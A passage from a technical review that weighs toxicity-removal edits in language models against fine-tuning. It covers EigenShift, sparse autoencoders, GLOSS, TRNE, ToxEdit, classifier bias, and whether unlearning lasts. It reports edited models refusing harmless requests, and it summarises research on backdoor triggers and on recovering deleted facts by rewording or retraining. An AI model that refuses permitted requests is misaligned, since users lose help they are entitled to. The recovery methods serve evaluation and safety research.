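The sign may also explain some of the lists that contain no toxic words, which Duan and colleagues attributed to noise. In Qwen3-0.6B, the strongest direction in layer 12 gave "ratified" and "municip", and the one in the last layer gave "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". These words could instead come from the formal end of a direction that runs from encyclopaedic prose to swearing. Projecting the reversed vectors would help settle this, though it might not explain the first layer's list ("selected", "message"), which has no obvious theme.

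### Control without readable words

Some vectors strongly affect the output but have no readable content. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which capture the difference between a model's internal state with and without examples of a task. Adding such a vector can make the model perform the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Across 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, even vectors that worked more than 90% of the time produced incoherent lists of words when projected onto the vocabulary.

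Nadaf also looked for the right answers in the models' internal states. In 14 cases steering worked although the logit lens couldn't find the answer at any layer, and a tuned lens found it in only one. This part of the evidence is weaker because the tuned lens was a restricted version that could only rescale and shift each dimension, and because the states came from models without the added vector, which may not have been working out the answer at all. Nadaf is a single independent researcher and did not study toxicity. But if adding a vector can give a model the task of insulting someone in the same way, a search for toxic words would probably miss that vector.

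Other studies also find that a method that reads a model more accurately is not always better for changing it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares linear probes on networks where the correct effect of an intervention is known. Steering along the directions from the most accurate probes had no effect. Directions from probes with more than ten times the reading error mostly had the expected effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of how the model Minerva 7B handles false premises, concludes that the signal becomes readable as vocabulary in late layers, but that the model's response is not determined there. A more elaborate lens improved reading there but was no better than the logit lens for changing the model's behaviour.

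Anthropic similarly reports finding representations inside its Claude models that correspond to words for concepts the model is using. These representations affect the output in tasks that need reasoning, but they play no part in most of what the model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. Claude still interacted normally when the researchers blocked them. If a model produces a stereotype as automatically as it recalls a simple fact, these words may not reveal it.

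### Harm that needs no listed word

The sentence "She is surprisingly articulate for someone from that part of town" contains no word from a list of insults. A vector that promotes "surprisingly" or "articulate" looks harmless, and in most contexts it is. The insult comes from applying these words to a particular kind of person. Word lists can therefore miss stereotypes and veiled hostility, and flag "trash" in a sentence about waste collection.

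A longer list of bad words would not solve this, because a toxic association links a context to a continuation, and vocabulary projection shows only the continuation. Duan and colleagues note that a classifier or a measure of implicit bias could replace the list in GLOSS. This might select better directions, but the editor would then have to trust the classifier about a direction whose words look innocent. To see the context as well, the editor needs to know what activates the component. Geva and colleagues studied this by asking students to find patterns in the texts that activated each key.

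### EigenShift: splitting the final layer

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, in *Redefining Experts* (2025), look for something more reliable to read than single neurons. In Llama 3.1, only 7% of neurons scored above 0.55 as detectors of toxic text on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Their method, EigenShift, instead splits the unembedding matrix W into components with SVD:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ

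For a final internal state h, component i adds σᵢ(vᵢ · h)uᵢ to the token scores. The vector uᵢ has one entry per token, so sorting its entries shows exactly which words' scores the component raises or lowers. No later layer can change this contribution, so in this respect EigenShift edits the most readable part of the network.

To choose components, the team collected the states just before toxic and harmless tokens and calculated the difference in the average value of vᵢ · h between the two groups. They ranked the components by this difference and multiplied σᵢ by α for the top k. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with α = 0, which deletes the selected components.

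| Components deleted, out of 4,096 | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.13 | 6.23 |
| 5 | 9.42 | 6.24 |
| 41 | 9.37 | 6.26 |
| 410 | 9.21 | 6.75 |
| 1,024 | 4.71 | 9.84 |

The paper's headline result, a 58% reduction in toxicity, requires deleting a quarter of all the components. To check the top 30 words of each one, an editor would have to read 30,720 words. A person could easily check five components, but the apparent modest reduction from deleting only five is doubtful. Toxicity fell from 11.13% to 9.28% when the same five were weakened by only 10%, and to 9.36% when they were reversed. Since such different edits had nearly the same result, most of the fall probably has another cause, such as a difference in how the team measured the unedited model.

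The number of components is large partly because SVD splits the matrix by size rather than by meaning, so it can spread one toxic direction over many components. If the direction were spread evenly over 1,024 components, its cosine with each would be 1/32, or about 0.03.

As the paper describes it, the selection rule also has a flaw. Reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged but reverses the sign of the difference used for ranking. A component strongly related to toxicity can therefore be at the top or the bottom of the ranking, depending on which signs the software arbitrarily assigns. Ranking by the absolute value of the difference would avoid this.

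Shaik and colleagues say their method turns a model into "human-readable semantic axes". A diagram labels some of these axes "Let's be rude" and "Be brutally honest", but the labels illustrate the team's hypothesis and did not come from interpreting actual components.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an internal state x as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

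x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_N d_N

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation hᵢ, which is zero for most text. Features far outnumber dimensions, with about 25,000 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, for example. An editor can look up the passages that activate a feature and the words it promotes, and so learn about both the context and the continuation.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used public autoencoders to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. A person can follow every step of their feature selection. They ran a series of profane and derogatory terms through each autoencoder and noted which features responded most strongly or most often. After reading automatically generated explanations of these features, they discarded the irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer.

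Setting a toxic feature to zero lowered the toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, less than DPO did in either model. Steering, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the feature's direction from every token, reduced toxicity much more. It brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, but at a strength of 1.5 or more, nearly all of the text was incoherent. In Gemma, it lowered toxicity to 0.11 with little change in fluency.

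Suppose a feature's highest activation is 10 and its activation on one token is 3. Setting it to zero subtracts 3d, which is exactly what the editor has read about. Steering at strength 2 subtracts 20d, which leaves −17d, and it subtracts the same amount from tokens where the feature was absent. The larger reductions therefore came from adding the opposite of a readable feature rather than removing it. Goyal and colleagues also tried steering only on tokens that activate a toxic feature, which is closer to removal. This worked nearly as well as constant steering in Gemma but less well in GPT-2.

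Features that are easier to describe can be harder to remove. When the team replaced Gemma's autoencoder of about 16,000 features with one of 65,000, the toxic features split into narrower ones, and steering with the best single one left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. Steering with all the narrower features together reduced the gap to 0.01. An editor who finds a feature with a clear toxic meaning may have found only part of what needs to be removed.

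Goyal and colleagues argue that this method makes models auditable, because people can inspect the tokens that activate a feature most. This is an advantage over a bare word list. But inspection did not prevent GPT-2 from collapsing, and an editor could not have predicted the collapse from an accurate description of a profanity feature. Goyal and colleagues also acknowledge that their manual selection may miss unclear or context-dependent toxicity. Like Pettyjohn's subtraction, the method changes activations rather than weights.

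### Reading the examples instead of the weights

People can read the training examples used in fine-tuning, but not the changes it makes to the weights, because DPO lowers toxicity through tiny shifts in many neurons. A reviewer could go through a few hundred of the 24,576 pairs that Lee and colleagues used, find mislabelled ones, and notice that the preferred answers sound like Wikipedia. Examples can also show a veiled insult in context, which a word list can't. ProFS and GLOSS also start from pairs of sentences, so their users can read both the examples and the words.

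Reading the training examples helps explain why a model changed, but it is a poor way to predict how far the change will spread. A model edited with DINM, which trains on a single example, refused a harmless question about the International Criminal Court. Someone who had read that example would be unlikely to have predicted the refusal.

### A fair test of interpretability

A fair test would measure whether reading the removed items helps people predict which outputs change. Researchers would collect a model's answers to a few hundred prompts before and after editing it. Readers would see the prompts and only the original answers, then mark the answers they expect to change. The prompts should include ordinary insults, veiled ones, and harmless sentences that contain the listed words.

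The comparison groups matter most. Some readers should know only that the edit is meant to reduce toxicity, and others should see the word list of a randomly chosen component. If readers with the real list predicted 70% of the changes correctly and readers who knew only the purpose predicted 68%, the list would add almost nothing, however convincing it looked. Another group could read the training pairs of a model fine-tuned to the same toxicity score and predict that model's changes.

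The test should also check whether the editor can control the result by editing the list. In the earlier two-dimensional example, subtracting a memory of "lazy" and "obnoxious" lowered the score of each word by 0.9. Suppose the editor crosses out "obnoxious" because it is acceptable in a book review, and rebuilds the memory from "lazy" alone. The score of "obnoxious" still falls by 0.4 because the two words' vectors overlap, so crossing it out undoes only a little more than half of the original drop.

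## What removal costs compared with fine-tuning

An edit that people can read is still a poor choice if it harms the model more than fine-tuning does. Few experiments directly test whether it does, because most editing papers compare their method only with other edits. The best evidence comes from Duan and colleagues, who applied GLOSS and DPO to the same six models.

### GLOSS and DPO on the same models

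GLOSS used 500 pairs of sentences and DPO used 2,000. The team also tested self-examination, which doesn't change the weights. The model judges its own answer and, if it finds the answer harmful, tries up to three more times before refusing. The table shows toxicity scores on provocative prompts, with perplexity in brackets.

| Model | Unedited | DPO | GLOSS | Self-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
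| Qwen3 4B | 0.471 (11.85) | 0.368 (12.85) | 0.262 (14.03) | 0.275 (11.85) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 (10.60) | 0.392 (11.28) | 0.253 (11.38) | 0.243 (10.62) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 (9.67) | 0.292 (9.92) | 0.214 (10.14) | 0.242 (9.66) |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 (13.24) | 0.367 (13.96) | 0.283 (14.27) | 0.304 (13.23) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 (9.71) | 0.275 (10.71) | 0.245 (11.16) | 0.248 (9.71) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 (15.76) | 0.291 (15.16) | 0.228 (17.37) | 0.276 (15.87) |

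In all six models, GLOSS reduced toxicity more than DPO, but DPO gave lower perplexity. GLOSS also had lower toxicity in all six on a second set of about 1,500 longer prompts. DPO's output was less repetitive in five of the six models. On a test of how closely the output resembled Wikipedia text about the same subject, each method scored better in three models. Duan and colleagues say that GLOSS preserves the models' abilities better, which is true compared with ProFS but not with DPO.

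Another comparison is how much toxicity each method removes per point of added perplexity. In Llama 3.1, GLOSS lowered the toxicity score by 0.182 and raised perplexity by 1.45, a reduction of 0.126 per point, compared with 0.152 for DPO. By this measure DPO was more efficient in four of the models, though only narrowly in Qwen3 4B, and GLOSS was more efficient in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J. The measure probably favours DPO, since the first reductions in toxicity tend to raise perplexity the least and DPO stopped earlier.

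DPO may also have performed below its potential. It lowered Qwen3 8B's toxicity by only 13%, whereas Lee and colleagues, who made many more training pairs, reduced Llama 2's by 62%. Duan and colleagues ran the DPO baseline with default settings but chose GLOSS's threshold, number of directions and layers separately for each model. A better-tuned DPO might match GLOSS on toxicity, though perhaps with a larger increase in perplexity. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, DPO halved Llama 3.1's toxicity but doubled its perplexity.

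GLOSS has a clearer advantage in needing less data. With 200 pairs, it lowered Llama 3.1's toxicity to 0.279, about the level DPO reached with 2,000, although perplexity was higher, at 11.77.

Self-examination gave lower toxicity than DPO in all six models and came close to GLOSS, with almost no change in perplexity. But perplexity can't measure the method's drawbacks, because it leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged. Self-examination makes answers slower and refusals more frequent, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

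### How strong edits break a model

GLOSS raised perplexity by at most 18% in these tests. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) found that other edits can do far more damage. They tested two methods that need no retraining, using five small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Their first method, Meow2X, changes activations. It calculates each attention or MLP layer's average output on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts, μ_t and μ_n, and scores the layer by adding up the absolute differences:

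S = Σ |μ_t − μ_n|, summing over the numbers in the vector

Meow2X scales down everything the highest-scoring layers write to the residual stream. With strength s, "deactivation" multiplies their output by 1 − s, and "dampening" by 1 − s/2. "Adaptive" scaling weakens a layer more if a few of its neurons account for most of the difference. At s = 0.6, deactivation keeps 40% of a layer's output and dampening keeps 70%, whether or not that output is related to toxicity.

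The five models, two sets of prompts, three choices of component (attention, MLP or both) and three kinds of scaling make 90 configurations. Beniwal and Singh report that deactivation and dampening reduced toxicity by an average of 25%. Perplexity usually changed little, but in one configuration deactivating MLP layers raised Llama 3.2 3B's perplexity from 13.0 to 135.4. Adaptive scaling raised the same model's perplexity from 13.6 to 139.3, although Beniwal and Singh write that it reliably avoids this problem. Only dampening kept every increase below 10 points. The smaller changes are hard to interpret because the unedited Gemma 2 2B's perplexity on one set of prompts varied from 7.7 to 32.5 between configurations, when it should have been constant.

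The second method, TRNE (Toxicity Reduction via Neuron Editing), changes the weights. It selects layers by comparing gradients on toxic and neutral texts. If k is the average input to an MLP layer's second matrix W on toxic text, and n is the average on neutral text, the new matrix is

W′ = W − α W(k − n) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

At strength α = 1, the edit gives W′k = Wn for the average toxic input, which is the original layer's output for the average neutral input. Higher strengths overshoot. At α = 20, the output is Wn − 19W(k − n), which is 19 times as far from the neutral output as the original was, in the opposite direction.

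TRNE limits the size of each change to 10% of the size of W, but this is a loose limit for an edit that acts along a single direction. If a matrix amplifies 2,000 directions equally, its overall size is √2,000, or about 45, times its effect on any one of them. A 10% change along a single direction can therefore be about 4.5 times as strong as the matrix's normal effect in that direction.

The edit probably changes neutral text too, because toxic and neutral sentences share grammar and common words. Beniwal and Singh argue that neutral text passes through unchanged because its inputs are orthogonal to k, the average toxic input. But suppose k = (3, 1) and the average neutral input is n = (3, 0), where the first number represents what the two kinds of text have in common. The edit's effect on an input h is proportional to k · h / ‖k‖², which is 1 for k and 9/10 for n, so average neutral text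 receives 90% of the correction that average toxic text does. ROME reduces this problem with the matrix C⁻¹, but TRNE has no equivalent.

The table shows TRNE's effect on MLP layers. Two classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, judged whether each output was unsafe.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Unsafe, Llama Guard (%) | Unsafe, PolyGuard (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 2 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 28.2 → 24.8 | 29.9 → 30.7 |
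| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 5 | 2.2 → 1.0 | 37.8 → 32.2 | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 10 | 2 | 4.4 → 3.0 | 44.6 → 29.8 | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10 | 5 | 2.6 → 2.6 | 44.8 → 38.2 | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 20 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 39.8 → 0.0 | 22.2 → 9,297 |

Removal worked well in TinyLlama, where it cut unsafe output by a third and raised perplexity by 11%. The gain in Gemma could be due to chance, since PolyGuard's figures for the same unedited Llama model differ by two percentage points between rows.

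The model in the last row no longer produces language, yet both classifiers rate it perfectly safe. When Beniwal and Singh made the same strong edit to ten layers of Gemma 2 2B, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 1,744.6, but PolyGuard found 21 percentage points more unsafe output than before the edit. A collapsed model's toxicity score can apparently rise or fall, so it means little without a check on text quality.

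The two classifiers also gave different results for edits to attention layers. Llama Guard's scores improved, but PolyGuard flagged 4.6 percentage points more output as unsafe in TinyLlama and 3.6 more in Llama. Beniwal and Singh suggest that these edits caused more refusals, which PolyGuard penalises. The method may also be at fault. If a matrix has as many inputs as outputs, TRNE as they describe it subtracts k − n from the output instead of W(k − n). The vector k − n is in the matrix's input space, so this shifts the output in a more or less arbitrary direction.

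The TRNE paper recommends strengths of 1 to 5 in three to five layers. It did not test fine-tuning, which can also ruin a model, as gradient ascent did in Ilharco and colleagues' experiment. But DPO, a fine-tuning method, uses a loss that discourages the model from drifting far from a frozen copy of itself throughout training, whereas TRNE applies its formula once and does not check how the model behaves afterwards.

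### When an edited model refuses harmless requests

An edit can also make a model refuse harmless requests while leaving it fluent enough to pass the usual tests. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, call this over-editing. To measure it, they gave models harmless requests before and after an edit and scored how similar the two answers were in meaning. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The safety figures are averages over the four generalisation tests in SafeEdit, the DINM team's benchmark.

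| Version | Safe responses (%) | Similarity on harmless requests | Fluency | Knowledge questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.0 | – | 7.89 | 64.8 | 25.8 |
| One layer fine-tuned | 90.6 | 64.7 | 6.42 | 63.0 | 25.5 |
| DINM | 99.4 | 3.9 | 1.20 | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6 | 95.4 | 8.07 | 62.7 | 26.1 |
| ToxEdit without its detector | 99.3 | 6.7 | 2.47 | 57.3 | 25.1 |

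After DINM, the model's scores on two standard tests, knowledge questions and summarisation, hardly fell, but its answers to harmless requests had almost nothing in common with the original ones. When asked which foods are good for someone who is sick, the model produced repeated apologies. B-TAP had a similar side effect in Llama.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, ToxEdit, applies the edit only to prompts that seem harmful. They copy the second matrix in one MLP layer and train the copy so that the model gives a safe answer to a harmful prompt, much as DINM does. A linear classifier checks the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, and the model uses the edited matrix instead of the original only if the classifier detects a harmful request. The classifier worked best between layers 10 and 15.

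With ToxEdit, about 98% of responses from Llama 2 and Mistral were also safe, averaged over the same four tests, and the similarity scores were 98.0 and 94.6. Most of this success is due to the classifier, since without it the edited matrix harmed Llama 3's ordinary answers about as much as DINM did. When the classifier was trained on 1,000 examples from other sources instead of the original 6,000, the model remained almost completely safe, but the similarity score fell to about 65.

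ToxEdit avoids the side effects of removal largely by keeping the original matrix in the model and using it for every prompt that the classifier labels harmless. This works for harmful requests, which are usually recognisable as such. It would do little about the toxic associations that Gehman and colleagues studied, where a harmless prompt leads to an insult, because the classifier runs on the prompt before the model has written the continuation.

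Lu and colleagues did not compare ToxEdit with DPO, so their results don't show whether ordinary safety fine-tuning causes less over-editing. Their single-layer fine-tuning did less harm than DINM, with a similarity score of 64.7, but it was less safe.

### What perplexity misses

Perplexity is an average over the tokens in a text, so it can hide serious errors on a few of them. If perplexity rises from 10 to 11, the average log-probability of the correct token has fallen by ln(1.1), or about 0.095. The model might be slightly worse at predicting every token. Or it might predict 49 tokens out of 50 as well as before and give the remaining one less than a hundredth of its former probability, since 50 × 0.095 is about 4.8 and exp(4.8) is about 120. If that token is usually a "not" or a digit in a calculation, the model has become much less useful.

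Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts each next word of someone else's text when given the correct words before it, not whether the model can reason to an answer or follow an instruction. In the CausalDetox experiment, for instance, steering made Llama 3 8B worse at math word problems without changing its perplexity.

Duan and colleagues did not test reasoning or instruction following, so GLOSS and DPO may differ in ways their comparison doesn't show. They also scored only the first ten tokens of each continuation for toxicity. One of their examples of success, with a toxicity score of 0.012, is a continuation from the edited Qwen3 8B that repeats "I'm not interested in your business" until it reaches the length limit.

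### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

Errors in toxicity scores affect some groups of people more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews several older studies of this problem. In one from 2019, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In another from 2021, a widely used scoring service rated the accounts of many drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

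A method can lower toxicity scores by making a model worse at a dialect or at writing about a minority. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that the detoxification methods of the time reduced text quality most when the prompt was in African American English or mentioned a minority identity. They blamed the toxicity datasets, in which harmless features of a dialect often appear in text labeled "toxic".

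Newer methods could easily repeat the mistake. ProFS removes a direction in GPT-2 Medium that promotes "kinda" as well as insults, and GLOSS ranks directions with a list of bad words that some communities use among friends. Preference training carries the same risk. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which learn from people's preferences between answers, matched human judgements about 4% less often on African American Language than on mainstream English, and frequently scored the mainstream version of a text higher. DPO trains on the same kind of preferences. Researchers could compare the harm from removal and training by adjusting both methods to give the same toxicity score, then measuring perplexity separately on text in each dialect. Duan and colleagues measured perplexity only on Wikipedia text, which contains little dialect.

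Many of the scores in this field depend on Perspective API, a service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will close after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. They point out that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering its versions, so scores from different years may not be comparable. They cite a 2023 study that rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. That is about as large as the reductions GLOSS achieved, so if an edit seemed to halve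 toxicity but the before and after scores came from different versions, the edit might have had no effect.

Comparisons within a single paper are safer than comparisons across papers, if the team scored all its outputs at about the same time. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but nobody will be able to score a newly edited model's output on the same scale after Perspective closes.

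Both Ilharco and colleagues and Duan and colleagues used Detoxify. As Hartmann and colleagues note, it was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, and its documentation warns that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. GLOSS's strongest directions mostly promote swear words, so removing them will lower the Detoxify score even if the model's stereotypes stay the same.

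Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. They also warn against using the same tool both to select the training data and to grade the resulting model, because it will not detect its own errors.

### Computing cost

Supporters of removal often say that it avoids expensive retraining. Duan and colleagues give no running times, but a rough estimate is possible. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Training takes about six, and DPO needs another two for the frozen copy. GLOSS runs 500 pairs of sentences through the model once, while a single pass of DPO trains on 2,000 pairs, so DPO needs

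(4,000 × 8) / (1,000 × 2) = 16

times as much computation if all sentences are equally long. (Duan and colleagues trained only low-rank corrections in the larger models, which lowers the figure somewhat.)

Removal saves little computing time in absolute terms. For a model with 8 billion weights and sentences of 30 tokens, one pass of DPO takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about 20 seconds on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Even with several passes and substantial overhead, training would take minutes. Memory is a bigger obstacle because full training stores gradients and other values for every weight, though low-rank corrections greatly reduce this too.

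Finding good settings can take more computation than the edit itself. Suppose someone tests 50 combinations of threshold, number of directions and layers for GLOSS, each on 1,199 prompts, with 30 tokens per prompt and continuation. This takes nearly four times as much computation as one pass of DPO. DPO also has settings to tune, so neither method has an obvious advantage here.

Methods that locate individual memories need more computation. A prompt of ten tokens in a model with 48 layers has 480 internal states, and causal tracing restores them one per run. Tracing 1,298 such prompts, the number Das and colleagues used, would take about 623,000 runs, or 13 times the computation of the DPO pass above for a model of the same size. Pettyjohn's lenses for GPT-2 Small took about 1,440 GPU hours. Beniwal and Singh estimate that renting one H100 GPU for a month, enough for all their experiments,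 costs $5,364, but they don't say how much of that time a single edit would take.

Some methods also add computation every time the model answers. GLOSS and DPO do not, since the finished model is the same size as the original. ToxEdit adds a small classifier and a second copy of one matrix, which is less than 1% of the weights in Llama 3 8B. Self-examination requires the model to reprocess every answer and sometimes generate a new one. For a model that answers millions of questions, this would soon take more computation than applying either GLOSS or DPO.

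## What is left behind after removal

Advocates of removal argue that an edit can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks if it lasts, whereas safety fine-tuning leaves toxic vectors in the weights. Safety fine-tuning can indeed wear off. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) briefly trained each of six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Nobody had deliberately included toxic text in this data, but toxic output rose in five of the six models. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs for the four models whose developers also published a pretrained version.

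| Model | Pretrained | Chat version | Chat version after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

The extra training undid 86% of the developers' toxicity reduction in Llama 3.1 and 90% in Gemma 2. Some of the increase may have another cause, since the older Gemma model ended up more toxic than its pretrained version. Training on instructions might also make a model more likely to continue a prompt it would previously have declined.

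None of this shows that removal lasts any longer. Most experiments on how long removal lasts concern facts, which are easier to check than toxicity because a factual question has one right answer.

### Why a toxicity score cannot tell suppression from erasure

Suppose a key-value pair in an MLP layer adds 2 to the score of "lazy" after the name of a nationality. One editor deletes the pair. Another leaves it in place and makes a later layer subtract 2 in the same context. The two edited models produce identical output, so any classifier will give them the same toxicity score.

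Suppose someone then trains both models on harmless text, and this happens to halve the later layer's subtraction in the second model. The nationality again raises the score of "lazy" in that model, this time by 1, which multiplies the word's probability by about 2.7 before rescaling. The association does not return in the first model. Researchers have to look inside the models or train them further to tell them apart.

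A model can also score low when toxic associations still show in its output. If an edit lowers the chance of an insult to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 25 continuations of a prompt will contain no insult 97.5% of the time. A differently worded prompt may produce the insult much more often.

Even with verbatim text, tests of output don't settle whether anything is left behind after removal. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on data that included slightly altered Wikipedia passages and sequences with a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model repeat one particular token. They tried eleven methods that delete neurons or weights. All eleven almost completely stopped the model from reproducing the altered passages, but ten left it reproducing at least 93% of the backdoor sequences. Only the team's own method, BalancedSubnet,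 eliminated these, and it raised perplexity from 63 to 72. Fine-tuning on ordinary text and corrected sequences also eliminated them and lowered perplexity to 58, though it took four times as long.

A backdoor resembles a toxic association more closely than a memorised passage does, because one trigger works in many contexts. The backdoor result is therefore discouraging for removing toxic associations. Even BalancedSubnet's success does not prove erasure, because Sakarvadia and colleagues measured memorisation by whether the model completes a sequence from its opening.

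### Recovering deleted facts from other wordings and earlier layers

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) reports the closest test of the edits that Das and colleagues used. Patil and colleagues deleted facts from GPT-J one at a time with ROME and MEMIT, then tried to recover them. They counted a deletion as failed if the right answer was among 20 candidates extracted from the model, because someone looking for private information can often try several answers.

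They collected candidate answers in two ways. They applied the logit lens to intermediate layers, where a deleted answer often becomes one of the likely tokens and then disappears before the last layer. They also reworded the prompt automatically and sampled the model's answers. The table shows results for 587 facts that GPT-J knew. The "usual score" measures how far the edit changed the intended probability on the original prompt, and 100 is complete success.

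| Edit | Usual score | Recovered from intermediate layers (%) | Recovered by rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, writing a meaningless answer | 99.6 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| ROME, making the right answer unlikely | 99.7 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| MEMIT, writing a meaningless answer | 87.5 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| MEMIT, making the right answer unlikely | 98.7 | 46.2 | 34.1 |

Writing a new answer leaves more of the old one behind than deletion does, probably because the new answer only has to outscore the old one. If the model gives "Spain" a score of 3, an edit that gives "dummy" a score of 10 changes the output without changing the score for "Spain". Das and colleagues' deletion also uses MEMIT to make a token unlikely, so the last row is the best available guide to what their method might leave behind. It suggests that deletion works better than editing, as they found for toxicity, but that the deleted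 content can often still be recovered.

Some of the answers recovered by rewording the question may be lucky guesses. Twenty sampled answers to a question about someone's native language could easily include the right one, even if the fact had been erased from the model's weights.

Patil and colleagues also designed edits to resist recovery. One version makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible at both the intermediate layers and the last layer. With ROME, this lowered the recovery rate at intermediate layers to 2.4%, but rewording the prompt still recovered 28% of the answers. Including paraphrases in the edit protected only against those exact paraphrases.

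### Retraining on other facts

Deleted knowledge may also return quickly when someone retrains the model. Its return is hard to interpret if the training text contains the deleted facts, because the model may be learning them again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining on different facts.

They start from a strict definition of erasure. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, the edited weights should give no clue to which year the model originally learned. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the original weights, and U(θ) the weights after removal. The information is gone if and only if

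I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the team approximated it. They removed a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Since none of the facts helps anyone guess another, a correct answer to a held-out question must come from information still in the weights.

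Deeb and Roger tested three removal methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One reverses training on the unwanted text while continuing ordinary training on other text. Another, called RMU, disturbs the model's internal states when it processes the unwanted subject. The third trains the model on wrong answers. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger removal didn't help much. With RMU, accuracy on the removed facts remained high after retraining even when the removal had ruined the model's other knowledge.

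The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions had four options and guessing alone would score 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. The model would then have recovered about 83% of its original advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge the methods were supposed to remove.

Facts that the team had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. With invented birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to what guessing would give. Experiments that plant an association by fine-tuning and then remove it may therefore make removal look more effective than it is.

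A model can also rebuild a deleted concept in a new place. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, deleted the half of DistilBERT's neurons that responded most to place names. The model's score for recognising names in text fell from 0.94 to 0.03 and returned to 0.92 after two passes through the training data. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had already responded to something similar. The recovery doesn't show that the knowledge had survived, because the retraining taught the task again. In DistilGPT2, deleting the place-name neurons also did less harm than deleting random ones, which suggests that the selection had not isolated the concept there. Still, the experiment shows why deleting toxic neurons might not last, since further training can start from remaining neurons with similar content.

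### Networks small enough to read exactly

Researchers must infer from a large model's behaviour whether it still stores a piece of knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two-layer networks whose stored knowledge a person can read directly from the weights. Each network learns several clauses, such as "inputs 1, 5, 9 and 12 are all true", and outputs whether at least one is true. A neuron that detects a clause has clearly positive weights on that clause's inputs.

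The team chose one clause as the unwanted concept and tuned each removal method so that the network stopped recognising that clause but still recognised the others. Ilharco and colleagues had tried two of the three methods, gradient ascent and task vectors, on toxic text. The third, distillation, trains a new network to imitate the old one on data that excludes the unwanted clause. The team then trained the edited networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data). They counted the clause as recovered when the network recognised at least 80% of its examples. Cosine distance compares the clause's weights before and after removal, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated.

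| Method | Cosine distance | Epochs to recover, training on the removed clause | Runs with recovery, training only on other clauses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 46 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 83 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | 0 |

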